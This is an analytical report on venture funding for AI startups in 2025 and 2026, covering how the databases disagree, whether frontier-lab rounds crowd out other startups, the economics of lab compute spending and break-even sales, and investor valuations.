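Between April and July 2026, KPMG also raised its figure for the first quarter of 2025 from $95.7 billion to $129.4 billion. The combined total for the two quarters barely changed, from $260.7 billion to $256.9 billion, so most of the revision moved money from one quarter to the other. The most likely cause is OpenAI's $40 billion round, announced at the end of March 2025. The first quarter of 2026 was therefore 3.5 times as large as the same quarter a year earlier in the April edition, but 2.6 times as large in the July edition. Yearly totals are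 steadier. PitchBook's US total for 2025 changed by less than 1% between its first two reports of 2026.

### What a valuation measures

Post-money valuations are even further from the amount of money invested. OpenAI's investors paid $122 billion for only about 14% of the company, and the new money in Anthropic's May round was less than 7% of the $965 billion valuation. A post-money valuation applies the latest investors' price to every share. This tends to overstate what the company is worth, because those investors usually pay the highest price so far and buy preferred shares, which are usually worth more than ordinary ones.

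OpenAI's valuation also includes money it might never receive. Subtracting the $122 billion round leaves a pre-money valuation of $730 billion. Without Amazon's conditional $35 billion, the post-money figure would be $817 billion. CB Insights lists the round at $122 billion with a valuation of $840 billion, which is $730 billion plus the $110 billion announced in February, so its entry combines the final round size with the earlier valuation.

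A startup that raises no new money keeps its old valuation in the databases. PitchBook's first-quarter report, reprinted in GamesBeat's *Q1 2026 hit big VC records*, says much of the value attributed to subscription software startups comes from 2021 deals and has probably declined since. For the leading labs, though, the last valuation may be too low. At the end of June, PitchBook estimated Anthropic's value at $1,014 billion and OpenAI's at $905 billion, 5% and 6% above their last-round valuations.

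This affects any comparison that ranks companies by value, but not the labs' share of funding, which is calculated only from the money invested. Crunchbase's list of private companies worth at least $1 billion gained $900 billion in value during the first quarter of 2026, about three times what startups worldwide raised in that quarter.

### Which companies count as AI, and in which layer?

PitchBook cautioned in its 2025 analysis that AI "should not be seen as a single sector". Its sector labels overlap. It tags Anthropic, for example, as AI and machine learning, big data, and subscription software, so adding up the sector totals would count Anthropic's funding three times.

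CB Insights gives each company one industry code, which avoids double counting but produces some strange groupings. Waymo is under taxi, limousine and vehicle rental services. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the neocloud Nscale are all under application and data integration software, so sorting the quarter's funding by code would not show how much went to frontier labs.

The AI label is just as loose. CB Insights' *State of Venture* (2026) counted $226 billion for AI companies worldwide in 2025, $15 billion more than Crunchbase did, and put their share of all venture funding at 48%. PitchBook defines the category more broadly, and its total for US companies alone came close to Crunchbase's worldwide figure. KPMG also applies the label generously, describing ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, as an AI-powered content platform and including its $3 billion round in the venture total.

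The split between layers is the least reliable part of the data. Waymo develops its own driving models but sells rides, so it counts as an application company here, although the press often lists it with the labs. Databricks sells tools for building AI, so it counts as infrastructure, but many of its customers use it for ordinary data analysis.

Moving Waymo between layers raises the labs' share of KPMG's total modestly, from 52.0% to 56.8%, but it changes the application figure far more. Waymo's $16 billion is nearly twice the $8.8 billion that S&P Global counted for all generative AI applications outside the labs in the first nine months of 2025, so this one disputed classification can determine whether application funding appears to be booming.

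### What venture totals leave out

Loans matter most for the neoclouds, but the labs can borrow too. OpenAI had an unused credit line of about $4.7 billion when it closed its round, according to Converge Digest.

Computing contracts and data centre leases are larger still. Dominguez (2026), in *Anthropic's $437.4B Commitments*, puts the company's commitments at $437.4 billion, while Rijo puts its purchase commitments and leases at $895.4 billion. The two figures probably cover different contracts or dates. They are about 3.5 and 7 times the equity Anthropic had raised by June. Commitments are promises to spend money over several years, so adding them to the funding total would be wrong, but they show how much computing the equity is expected to support.

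Venture figures also leave out money raised on the stock market. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it listed in June 2026, and the total rose to $85.7 billion after its banks used their option to sell extra shares. That was more than Anthropic raised in the largest venture round of the same quarter. Only part of the money could have gone to xAI's models, because SpaceX also builds rockets and satellites.

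The AI budgets of Google, Meta and other listed companies are missing for the same reason. In *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, Marciniak (2026) warns that venture investment, corporate capital spending and public research funding are different statistical categories, and that comparing incompatible measures can make AI investment look more exceptional than it is.

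When existing shares are sold, the money goes to employees and early investors rather than to the company. CB Insights counted 134 such sales in the first quarter of 2026. Of the 100 most valuable private companies, 34% have held one, compared with 1.1% of all venture-backed companies. Leaving these sales out is right for measuring what startups have to spend, but understates how much investors are paying for shares in the most sought-after companies.

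### Which claims hold under every definition?

The three labs' share of world venture funding is 58% using the announced amounts and Crunchbase's first total. It falls to 41% using KPMG's total, the largest of the three world totals, and making all the deductions at once. The deductions are Amazon's conditional $35 billion, the $12.5 billion of xAI's round that CB Insights leaves out, and $15 billion from Anthropic's February round, which is the most that Microsoft and Nvidia could have contributed to it. They reduce the labs' funding from $172 billion to $109.5 billion and KPMG's total from $330.9 billion to $268.4 billion.

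So three companies received at least two fifths of the world's venture capital in that quarter, under any reasonable definition. Their share was more than half on the announced amounts, but not after the deductions. OpenAI's share alone ranges from 29%, counting only its unconditional money against the rest of KPMG's total, to 43% on CB Insights' figures.

Claims about the exact split between infrastructure and applications are much less reliable, since they can depend on how one or two companies are classified. Growth rates for single quarters are also unreliable, as KPMG's revisions show. Comparisons over time are safer when they use full-year figures from one database.

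The sources disagree about whether startup funding grew in the first quarter of 2026 once OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Waymo are excluded. KPMG's April figures leave about $142 billion for all other startups, 11% more than the whole market raised in the previous quarter. Crunchbase's first total leaves $109 billion, compared with $118 billion for the whole previous quarter, and its later total leaves $117 billion. CB Insights' figures leave $110 billion, 23% less than its total for the previous quarter. These comparisons understate growth because they exclude the largest rounds from the first quarter but not from the quarter before. Even so, one quarter's data isn't enough to tell whether other startups were raising more money or less.

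## Have the labs' rounds taken money away from other startups?

The crowding-out claim is that other startups have raised less money, or accepted worse terms, than they would have if the labs had raised little. A fall in those startups' share of funding doesn't prove this, because their share also falls when total funding grows and the amount they raise stays the same.

Press coverage tends to rely on the share of venture money that goes to large deals. Fortune (2026) reported that deals of $100 million or more took 91% of US venture money in the first half of 2026. PitchBook's own figure, from Stanford and colleagues, is 87.5%. Smaller deals would total $37 billion at 91% and $51 billion at 87.5%.

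### A smaller share of a larger total

Deals under $100 million have fallen sharply as a share of US venture investment since 2024, but the annual amount invested in them has hardly changed. By PitchBook's count, they made up 43.8% of investment in 2024, 33.1% in 2025 and 12.5% in the first half of 2026. Multiplying by each period's total gives $94 billion, $106 billion and $51 billion, which put smaller deals on course for about $103 billion in 2026.

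| US venture investment ($ billion) | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals under $100 million | 94 | 106 | 51 |
| Frontier labs | 31 | 87 | 237 |
| Other companies' megadeals | 90 | 127 | 124 |
| **Total** | **215** | **319** | **413** |

The lab figures for 2024 and 2025 are Crunchbase's worldwide totals for foundation model companies, which include some foreign labs, so they slightly overstate the labs' share of the US total. The 2026 figure covers OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

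The labs' rounds haven't taken money from other startups dollar for dollar. Labs raised about $206 billion more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2024, yet all other startups raised $175 billion in those six months, compared with $184 billion in all of 2024. Other startups could still have raised less than they would have without the labs' rounds, and nearly all the growth outside the labs went to other very large rounds, such as Waymo's.

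### The fall came before the largest lab rounds

Rounds smaller than megadeals raised $254 billion worldwide in 2022, $167 billion in 2023, $156 billion in 2024 and $166 billion in 2025. These figures are CB Insights' totals for all deals minus its totals for megadeals. In the third quarter of 2026 the smaller rounds raised $38 billion, a slightly slower pace than in 2025.

Smaller rounds lost a third of their funding in 2023, when the labs raised only about $19 billion. US startups outside AI raised $96 billion that year, down from $152 billion. The labs can't have caused most of that drop, which is better explained by the end of the very low interest rates behind the 2021 boom. Funding for startups outside AI has since risen slightly, to $110 billion in 2025 and $57 billion in the first half of 2026, while lab rounds grew enormously.

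The timing doesn't settle the question, though. US stock indexes were near record highs by mid-2026, and smaller rounds might have recovered too if investors hadn't been able to put money into the labs. In that case, the labs' rounds would have taken money from other startups even if funding for those startups stayed flat.

The number of deals worldwide fell from 53,930 in 2022 to 33,532 in 2025, according to CB Insights. Kommersant reported a further fall of 18.1% in the first nine months of 2026 from a year earlier. AI deals fell by 21.4%, so deals outside AI fell by only about 16%. These figures fit better with investors passing over small AI startups in favour of a few large ones than with AI simply taking money from other industries, which should have made deals outside AI fall faster than AI deals.

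US deal counts conflict. PitchBook's total rose from 15,407 deals in 2024 to 16,348 in 2025. Hagar (2026), writing for SSTI, an organisation that promotes technology-based economic development, found only 1,346 deals under $100 million in the last quarter of 2025, 69% below the peak in early 2022. He also uses PitchBook data but leaves out deals of unknown value, while PitchBook's totals include an estimate of deals it has yet to record.

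Hagar's figures probably exaggerate the most recent part of the decline, because some deals are reported late. He first counted 1,787 deals for the second quarter of 2025, then the lowest in 20 quarters. His later article gives the third quarter as the previous low, and its percentages imply about 1,820 deals, so the second-quarter count must since have risen above that. But late reports are unlikely to erase a 69% drop. In an update to mid-2026, Hagar found that deals below $10 million were still declining while larger ones held steadier. The steepest fall was in deals under $500,000, which matter most to startups coming out of universities or working far from the main venture centres.

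### Whose money went to the labs?

Stanford argued in December 2025 that the year's four largest deals, worth $77.5 billion, were probably not diverting funds from other startups. Much of the money came from large technology companies, which were spending heavily on AI anyway. A cloud company that does not invest in a lab is more likely to build another data centre than to back small software firms. NVCA (2026) estimates that about 30% of AI venture investment in 2025, or roughly $67 billion, involved large cloud companies investing in labs.

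The size of the venture industry also supports Stanford's conclusion. US venture funds raised $72.4 billion in the first half of 2026, less than a third of what the three labs raised. Funds can also draw on money raised in earlier years, but they spread it over thousands of companies.

His argument is weaker for crossover investors, the hedge funds, mutual funds, sovereign wealth funds and other asset managers that buy into startups shortly before they list. These investors do choose between a lab and, say, a payments company two years from listing. In the first half of 2026 they took part in deals worth $325.1 billion, more than double the total for all of 2025, though that figure includes other investors' money. The number of deals they joined fell to its lowest level since 2019. Stanford and colleagues say crossover investors' new caution has hurt the growth-stage companies that used to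 rely on them.

Corporations are also backing fewer startups. They joined 21.1% of US deals in the half, the lowest share in a decade, and PitchBook says many are keeping cash to pay their own AI bills. If so, the cost of using AI is reducing startup funding separately from the labs' funding rounds.

Loans to venture-backed companies have become even scarcer. PitchBook recorded 280 loans in the half, compared with 1,119 in all of 2025, although the dollar total stayed high because of a few huge loans, including $20 billion for SpaceX. PitchBook traces the decline to 2022 and to the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, a major lender to startups, so the labs are at most one cause among several.

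### Cheap experiments and many small bets

The labs may also have helped other startups get funded, because their models make companies cheaper to start. *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) examines an earlier fall in costs. After Amazon began renting out computing power in 2006, founders of many internet companies no longer had to buy servers. Investors responded by giving small sums and little supervision to more startups, and by abandoning more of them, an approach the paper calls "spray and pray".

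A first round lets an investor find out whether a startup's idea works before investing more. Suppose an idea has a 2% chance of working. If it works, the investor puts in a further $10 million and ends up with a stake worth $100 million, a gain of $90 million. If it doesn't, the investor stops after the first test. The chance of success is worth 2% of $90 million, or $1.8 million, so a test is worth funding at $1 million but not at $5 million. At $5 million, an investor should fund only ideas with at least a 5.6% chance of success. At $1 million the threshold falls to 1.1%, so many more long shots get a first cheque, and most of them never get a second.

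Ewens and his co-authors also found that investors moved money towards ideas they could test quickly and cheaply, while a smaller share went to complex technologies, where early tests cost more and reveal less. Cheap software experiments can therefore put other kinds of startup at a disadvantage even when no lab is raising money.

PitchBook's figures for first rounds seem to show the same thing happening again. Stanford and colleagues estimate that 5,674 US companies raised their first venture round in the first half of 2026, which would put the year on course for a record of more than 10,000. Stanford's *2026 US Venture Capital Outlook* counted 5,722 in all of 2021, the previous high.

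The estimate needs some caution because it would make first rounds 59% of all US deals, compared with about 30% in 2021 and 2024. It would leave only about 3,970 later rounds in the half-year, a quarter fewer than the 2024 pace. Either the estimate is too high or follow-on funding has become much harder to get. A boom in first rounds is also hard to reconcile with the steep fall Hagar found in the smallest deals, unless first rounds have grown larger or more of them have undisclosed amounts.

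Of the startups that raised a first round in 2025, 12.1% of those in AI had raised again by mid-2026, compared with 6.9% of the others, though both groups have had little time to do so. Crowding out would produce this gap, but so would faster product development at AI companies, which lets them return to investors sooner.

### Prices for AI startups and everyone else

AI companies get much better prices. These are PitchBook's median pre-money valuations for the first half of 2026.

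| Round | AI ($ million) | Other startups ($ million) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series A | 83 | 44 | 1.9 |
| Series B | 267 | 134 | 2.0 |
| Series C | 648 | 398 | 1.6 |
| Series D and later | 4,250 | 644 | 6.6 |

Startups outside AI are still raising at higher valuations than before the boom. Their median Series A valuation of $44 million is about twice the $21 million that PitchBook records for all startups in 2020. Their median step-up, the increase in valuation from one round to the next, rose from 1.4 times in 2025 to 1.6 times in 2026. Flat or lower valuations accounted for 13.1% of US rounds, the smallest share since 2022, according to The Next Web's *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars* (2026).

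These medians leave out the companies that couldn't raise at all, and J.P. Morgan notes in PitchBook's report that many rounds outside the favoured groups don't disclose their terms, often because the terms are poor. *Venture Monitor* for the end of 2025 reports that 41% of US private companies worth $1 billion or more had not raised money since at least 2022. On Forge, a marketplace for shares in private companies, startups that last raised in 2021 trade at a median discount of 59.1%, while those that raised in 2026 trade at no discount. That gap is partly a correction of 2021's inflated prices, so the labs are not responsible for all of it.

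Higher prices also mean larger rounds, so the same amount of money funds fewer companies. The median Series A round grew from $14.0 million in 2025 to $19.4 million in the first half of 2026. A billion dollars would pay for 71 rounds at the 2025 median but only 52 at the 2026 median. Because the total for deals under $100 million was nearly flat, larger rounds alone could leave more founders without funding. Stanford and colleagues describe this as an era of "consensus deals", in which investors at every stage back the same few companies.

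### Fewer venture firms

The money that venture firms raise for themselves is similarly concentrated. Five firms took 73.1% of new US commitments in the first quarter of 2026, the next ten took 15.4%, and all the others shared 11.5%. Over the half year, Andreessen Horowitz, Founders Fund and Thrive Capital raised $34.8 billion between them, 48.1% of the total.

New venture firms have suffered most. The number of first-time funds that finished raising money fell from 479 in 2022 to 146 in 2025. Only 81 did so in the first nine months of 2026, and they accounted for about 4.5% of the money raised, according to Stanford and colleagues. This is the clearest sign of harm in the data, because new firms often back founders whom established firms overlook, and some later become large firms themselves.

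The labs' part in the decline of first-time funds is less clear. The decline had already begun by 2023, and PitchBook attributes it mainly to a shortage of exits, which has left limited partners with little cash to reinvest and a preference for managers they already know. The labs may have made this worse by staying private for so long, since their investors' gains remained on paper. The labs' listings could eventually help, but investors usually can't sell their shares for some months after a company lists.

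Large firms also offset part of the loss. Andreessen Horowitz made 46 seed and early-stage investments in the first quarter of 2026, and Stanford found that five of the 20 most active seed investors in 2025 were firms with multibillion-dollar funds. Founders may still find seed money, but from a smaller group of investors with similar tastes.

### The pull of the Bay Area

Companies in the San Francisco Bay Area raised $98.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or 69% of the US total. Anthropic raised $65 billion of that. Excluding that round, the Bay Area's share falls to 43%, still twice its 21% share of deals. Its share of deals was similar in the first nine months of 2025, at 22%, so the concentration is mainly in the size of rounds.

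Founders outside the Bay Area also have fewer local investors to ask for money. In early 2025, Bay Area firms held 44% of the country's unspent venture money, while firms outside the four main hubs (the Bay Area, New York, Boston and Los Angeles) held 16.5%. More than half of AI companies' first rounds in 2025 were in the Bay Area. Stanford expects smaller cities to have trouble keeping their best companies.

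Newer venture firms may be moving away from the Bay Area. Robbins (2026) reports in *As AI swallows San Francisco, emerging VCs find refuge* that New York has overtaken the Bay Area in fund closings by emerging managers for the first time in 20 years. Few new funds are closing anywhere, so New York could have taken the lead without closing more funds than before.

### The missing comparison

To measure crowding out, a researcher would need to know what investors would have done without the labs. One approach is to compare investors who got into a lab's round with similar investors who tried but couldn't. Suppose two funds each put $1 billion a year into ordinary startups. The first buys shares in a lab and cuts its other investments to $800 million. The second tries to invest in the lab but can't, and over the same period it cuts to $900 million because the market is weak. The first fund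 cut $200 million, but only the $100 million beyond the second fund's cut is evidence of crowding out.

Published figures don't show whether the labs' rounds have taken money away from other startups. They include a round's size and some of its investors, but usually not how much each one invested, so PitchBook has to credit crossover investors with the whole value of every deal they join. Investors who missed out on a lab's round rarely say so, and no one records the startups that asked for money and got none. Hagar notes that his data omits this unmet demand, so a fall in deals could in principle mean that fewer founders were asking. He thinks this is unlikely given the size of the fall, but he can't check.

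Even that comparison would miss part of the effect. If the labs' models make it cheaper to start a company, the labs add to the number of startups as well as competing with them for money, and both groups of investors would back those additional startups.

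## Why does a frontier lab need so much more capital than other startups?

A frontier lab spends billions of dollars developing a model before anyone can pay to use it, and it has to fund the next model before revenue from the current one has covered its cost. It also signs contracts for computing years before it knows how many customers it will have. Most application companies avoid both problems by paying for access to a finished model as they need it.

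### Where a lab's money goes

A frontier lab has four main costs. It pays for experiments that test new data, training methods and model designs, and for the final training run that produces the model it releases. It then pays to run that model for each customer request, which is called inference. It also pays its staff, partly in shares.

The best figures come from Anthropic's share prospectus, though they combine experiments with final training runs. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Its revenue was $16.286 billion and its operating loss was $693 million, so its operating costs were about $17.0 billion.

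| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $ billion | Share of operating costs |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for serving customers | about 2.4 | 14% |
| Compute for experiments and training | about 6.5 | 39% |
| Staff and everything else | about 8.0 | 47% |
| **Total** | **17.0** | **100%** |

Kahn's figure of $2.4 billion for serving customers fits the estimate by Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, that this took less than a third of the compute bill. Subtracting it from the total compute bill leaves $6.5 billion for research. Kahn described $9.7 billion as computing for research and development, but that is more than the whole compute bill, so it almost certainly includes researchers' pay and other research costs. The $6.5 billion may be a little high if Anthropic records the cost of serving free users elsewhere.

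Staff costs are harder to isolate. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, couldn't separate them from Anthropic's other expenses when it broke down the company's 2025 spending. Anthropic does disclose how much it pays staff in shares, which was $1.07 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses* (2026). That was about 6% of the quarter's operating costs, while compute cost nearly $10 billion, or more than half. In all of 2023, Anthropic spent only $433 million on compute, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026).

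OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, so it spent $2.60 for every dollar it earned. These figures come from audited accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron reported and the Financial Times verified, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The $34 billion covers all of OpenAI's operations, including research and pay. Close to half of it went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest but not its only compute supplier. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute alone in 2026.

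Both labs also report net losses far larger than their operating losses. OpenAI's net loss for 2025 was $60.4 billion, and its operating loss was $20.92 billion. Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, nearly all of it an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. When Anthropic's value rises, the notes are worth more, and the company records the increase as a loss but pays no cash.

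### What a final training run costs

Anthropic has disclosed enough for a rough estimate of how much research spending goes into final training runs. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

Anthropic's spending on research compute in the first half of 2026 would pay for about 30 training runs of 10²⁶ operations, at about $210 million each. This assumes a chip that rents for $3 an hour and sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, so each run would take about 69 million chip-hours. If renting chips cost twice as much, the same spending would pay for about 15 runs.

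So experiments, abandoned runs and a few larger models probably used most of the research compute. "Most" allows exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), thinks the company's largest models probably used more than 10²⁶ operations. Another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, confirmed that the limit includes training after pretraining.

Outsiders' earlier estimates of the cost of training particular models are now mainly of historical interest. They usually started from a guess at training compute, and Kaplan says public guesses about Claude have typically been too high. They also tended to cover only the final training run, which leaves out most of the costs a lab has to recover from sales.

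### How much a lab has to sell

A lab pays a fixed cost, F, for each model generation, however many customers it has. This cost includes the experiments and failed training runs as well as the final run. If the lab's gross margin is m, sales of S leave m × S to cover the fixed cost, so it breaks even when S equals F/m.

If a lab's fixed cost F is $5 billion and its margin m is 50%, it has to sell $10 billion to cover that cost before the model is superseded. An application company with the same margin and a fixed cost of $20 million has to sell only $40 million, or 1/250 as much. A company with a negative margin, as Harvey had in June 2026, can't cover its fixed cost by selling more, because it loses money on each sale.

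The time available matters as much as the total. Here is the annual rate of sales that each company needs with different model lifetimes.

| Time until superseded | Lab (F = $5 billion) | Application company (F = $20 million) |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | $5 billion | $20 million |
| 12 months | $10 billion | $40 million |
| 6 months | $20 billion | $80 million |
| 3 months | $40 billion | $160 million |

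The table assumes that sales start at their full rate. If they instead climb steadily from zero over 12 months, the lab still needs $10 billion in total sales but must reach a rate of $20 billion a year by the end. An application company may also have more time, because it can usually switch to a better model when one comes out and keep its product and customers, while a lab whose model has been overtaken may have to cut prices.

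A price cut reduces m. If the lab in the example lowers its prices by 20% and its running cost per unit doesn't change, its margin falls from 50% to 37.5%. Break-even sales rise to $13.3 billion, and because each unit sells for less, customers have to use the model 67% more for the lab to break even. Cheaper Chinese models are one source of pressure to cut prices. Anthropic lost about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026 to discounts and to lower prices on new models, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

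Anthropic's results fit the model reasonably well. Its margin in the first half of 2026 was about 85% if only the $2.4 billion is counted as the cost of serving customers. If the other $14.6 billion of operating costs is treated as fixed, Anthropic needed $17.1 billion in sales to break even, slightly more than its actual sales of $16.3 billion. It lost money in the first quarter and made an operating profit of $974 million in the second, when revenue rose by 144%.

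A lab can also recover the cost of every model and still run short of cash. Suppose its first model costs $5 billion and earns $6 billion after running costs, a profit of $1 billion. In the year it earns that $6 billion, the lab also spends $15 billion developing a second model, so it needs $9 billion from elsewhere. If the third model costs $45 billion, the second will have to earn far more than its own cost or the lab will need another, larger round. You's finding that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI suggests that both labs face a similar problem.

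### Paying for computing years ahead

Anthropic generated cash in the first half of 2026, which makes its $65 billion round in May harder to explain as a way of covering losses. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company's operations brought in $3.93 billion and that it spent only $482 million on equipment. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that by October Anthropic had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion.

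The capital a frontier lab raises backs its commitments to buy compute. Anthropic has contracts worth $417 billion that start in 2026 or 2027 and last from one to 20 years, and others worth $125 billion to $150 billion that start between 2028 and 2031 (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). The total value of its commitments had grown to $895.4 billion by November, about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. Google's cloud business accounts for $121.3 billion of that total, according to Rijo.

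Labs sign this early because suppliers have to find land and electricity and order chips before they can deliver anything, and because other buyers want the same capacity. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion, about half its compute bill, on compute at the higher short-term prices, and made an operating loss of $567 million. It hasn't disclosed how much extra it paid, but if short-term prices were at least 13% above long-term prices, buying the same compute under long-term contracts would have saved enough to avoid the loss.

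The opposite mistake is to reserve compute for customers who don't come. Tully finds that Anthropic can't cancel about 70% of the $630 billion in seven contracts listed in its October prospectus. It therefore owes about $441 billion over the coming years, whether or not it uses the capacity. That is about three times the $146.6 billion it had in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September.

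Suppose a lab has reserved $30 billion of compute for next year and expects $10 billion of other costs and $45 billion of sales, which would leave a profit of $5 billion. If demand grows a year later than expected, and the lab sells only $25 billion, it loses $6 billion if it can cancel 30% of the compute and $15 billion if it can't cancel any. A lab with little cash could fail that year, even if the expected demand were certain to come the year after.

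Demand is hard to forecast even one quarter ahead. If Anthropic's revenue had kept growing at the second quarter's rate, it would have reached about $28 billion in the third quarter, but it was $17 billion. The $11 billion difference is larger than Anthropic's total compute spending that quarter.

A lab can recover some of the value of idle capacity by using it for experiments or renting it out. xAI's owner, SpaceX, agreed to sell Anthropic up to $120.5 billion of computing on its Nvidia chips through 2029. But a lab with spare chips would probably have to rent them out at a low price, because other labs would have too many at the same time.

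Anthropic is also taking on more of the upfront cost of computing capacity. Under its Anthropic Direct plan, partners provide the buildings and power, and Anthropic equips some of the data centres with chips that it buys or leases. Tully estimates that chips and other equipment make up around 80% of a data centre's cost. This approach should make each unit of compute cheaper over time, but it takes much more capital at the start than renting from a cloud company. In mid-November, Anthropic planned to sell 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees (*Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026).

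### Does capability simply follow spending?

Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get more out of the same compute, has driven most of the growth in the capabilities of Anthropic's models in recent years. The best-funded lab therefore won't necessarily have the best model.

Some of his evidence concerns pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than its o3 but scored lower, at 137 against 149. The gains came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked.

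These comparisons show that capability can rise without a better pretrained model, but the gains may not have been cheap, because reinforcement learning uses compute as well. The index scores also came from tests with different settings.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports, from OpenAI's data, that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, but measures of capability haven't sped up to match. The loss was measured on text from OpenAI's own codebase, so it may not reflect other skills well.

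Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models on different combinations of publicly known training recipes and public data sets, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Newer data cut the compute needed to reach the same test results by a factor of 12, and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The ratio may be different at a frontier lab, because their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, ten million times fewer than 10²⁶, and their test questions were fairly easy. But if data matters this much, part of what looks like algorithmic progress comes from the money labs spend on collecting and filtering good data.

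Some methods also work well only in large training runs, so only companies that can afford those runs benefit. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A small startup that tested it would see almost no benefit and might drop it. Davidson doubts that this effect distorts the labs' own measurements of progress much, because he thinks they probably repeat them every few months. A startup that can't afford runs near the frontier can't check its results this way.

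Spending doesn't seem to decide which frontier lab leads. Epoch AI judges that Anthropic almost certainly had much less compute than OpenAI in 2025, yet Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $65 billion by July 2026, according to the research firm Sacra. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's was a little over $40 billion in August. Sales are an imperfect measure of capability, and the two companies may calculate the rate differently, but the difference is large. Inflection raised $1.3 billion and still didn't stay among the leaders.

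Spending seems to matter more for getting into the leading group than for a lab's place within it. The five labs with the most compute at the end of 2025 were OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceX's xAI, and all five train models at or near the frontier. Kaplan's point about algorithms is consistent with his view that compute is "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments. The need for experiments also fits Anthropic's accounts, in which research takes far more compute than a final training run of 10²⁶ operations would need.

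Cheaper training runs may therefore do little to reduce the capital a lab needs. A lab that learns to train the same model with a tenth of the compute can use the rest for more experiments, and its competitors will probably do the same. McCandlish expects AI systems to do more of the algorithmic research, and says progress could then speed up even if training runs barely grow, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Those systems would also need compute to run and to do experiments.

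## Why do investors pay these prices, and have stock markets borne them out?

Private investors bought Anthropic shares in May 2026 at a pre-money valuation of $900 billion, although the company's revenue in 2025 was only $4.6 billion. Five arguments support paying prices like this, and they are largely independent, so an investor can reject one and still buy. Two stock market listings have since partly tested some of these prices.

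### Growth in sales

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was more than three times its total for 2025, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). By October 31 its run rate, which scales up recent sales to a full year, was about $81 billion. It had risen by $10 billion in a month, according to *Anthropic’s IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation* (Dina, 2026). The price investors paid in May was 196 times 2025 revenue but only 11 times the October run rate, so it wasn't outlandish for those who expected this growth.

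Growth can stop with little warning. OpenAI ended November with a revenue run rate of about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its target for the quarter (Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026)). It has been seeking money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, or 25 times that run rate. If investors pay only eight times sales in five years' time, a buyer who wants to earn 15% a year needs OpenAI's sales to grow by about 44% a year, to more than $310 billion, and by more if new shares dilute the buyer's stake.

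### The power law, and the exit it needs

The usual defence of paying almost any price for a leading lab is that missing a winner costs far more than backing a loser. An investor who puts $10 million into each of ten labs and loses nine of the stakes still doubles the money if the tenth returns 20 times. Leaving out that winner would have cost $200 million in proceeds, compared with the $10 million saved by leaving out a loser. 鲍 makes the same point about smaller venture firms in *三家AI公司估值超5万亿美元、超过45年科技IPO首日估值总和*, arguing that most of them will miss the few deals that produce the era's returns.

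The power-law argument depends on how large a multiple is still available. If winners return M times the stake and losers return nothing, an investor makes money only if more than one pick in M succeeds. Breaking even takes one success in 20 when winners return 20 times the stake, but one in two when they return only twice the stake. The power law is therefore a good reason to back many labs early, but a much weaker reason to join a round at $900 billion.

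Anthropic raised $65 billion in its May round at a post-money valuation of $965 billion, so an investor who put in $1 billion got 0.104% of the company. If later share issues dilute that stake by 20%, it falls to 0.083%, and the company has to be worth $1.21 trillion for the stake to be worth $1 billion again. In general, the exit value has to equal the post-money valuation times the desired multiple, divided by the fraction of the stake that remains after dilution.

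| Return on the investment | Exit needed after 8% dilution ($ trillion) | Exit needed after 20% dilution ($ trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| Money back | 1.05 | 1.21 |
| 2 times | 2.10 | 2.41 |
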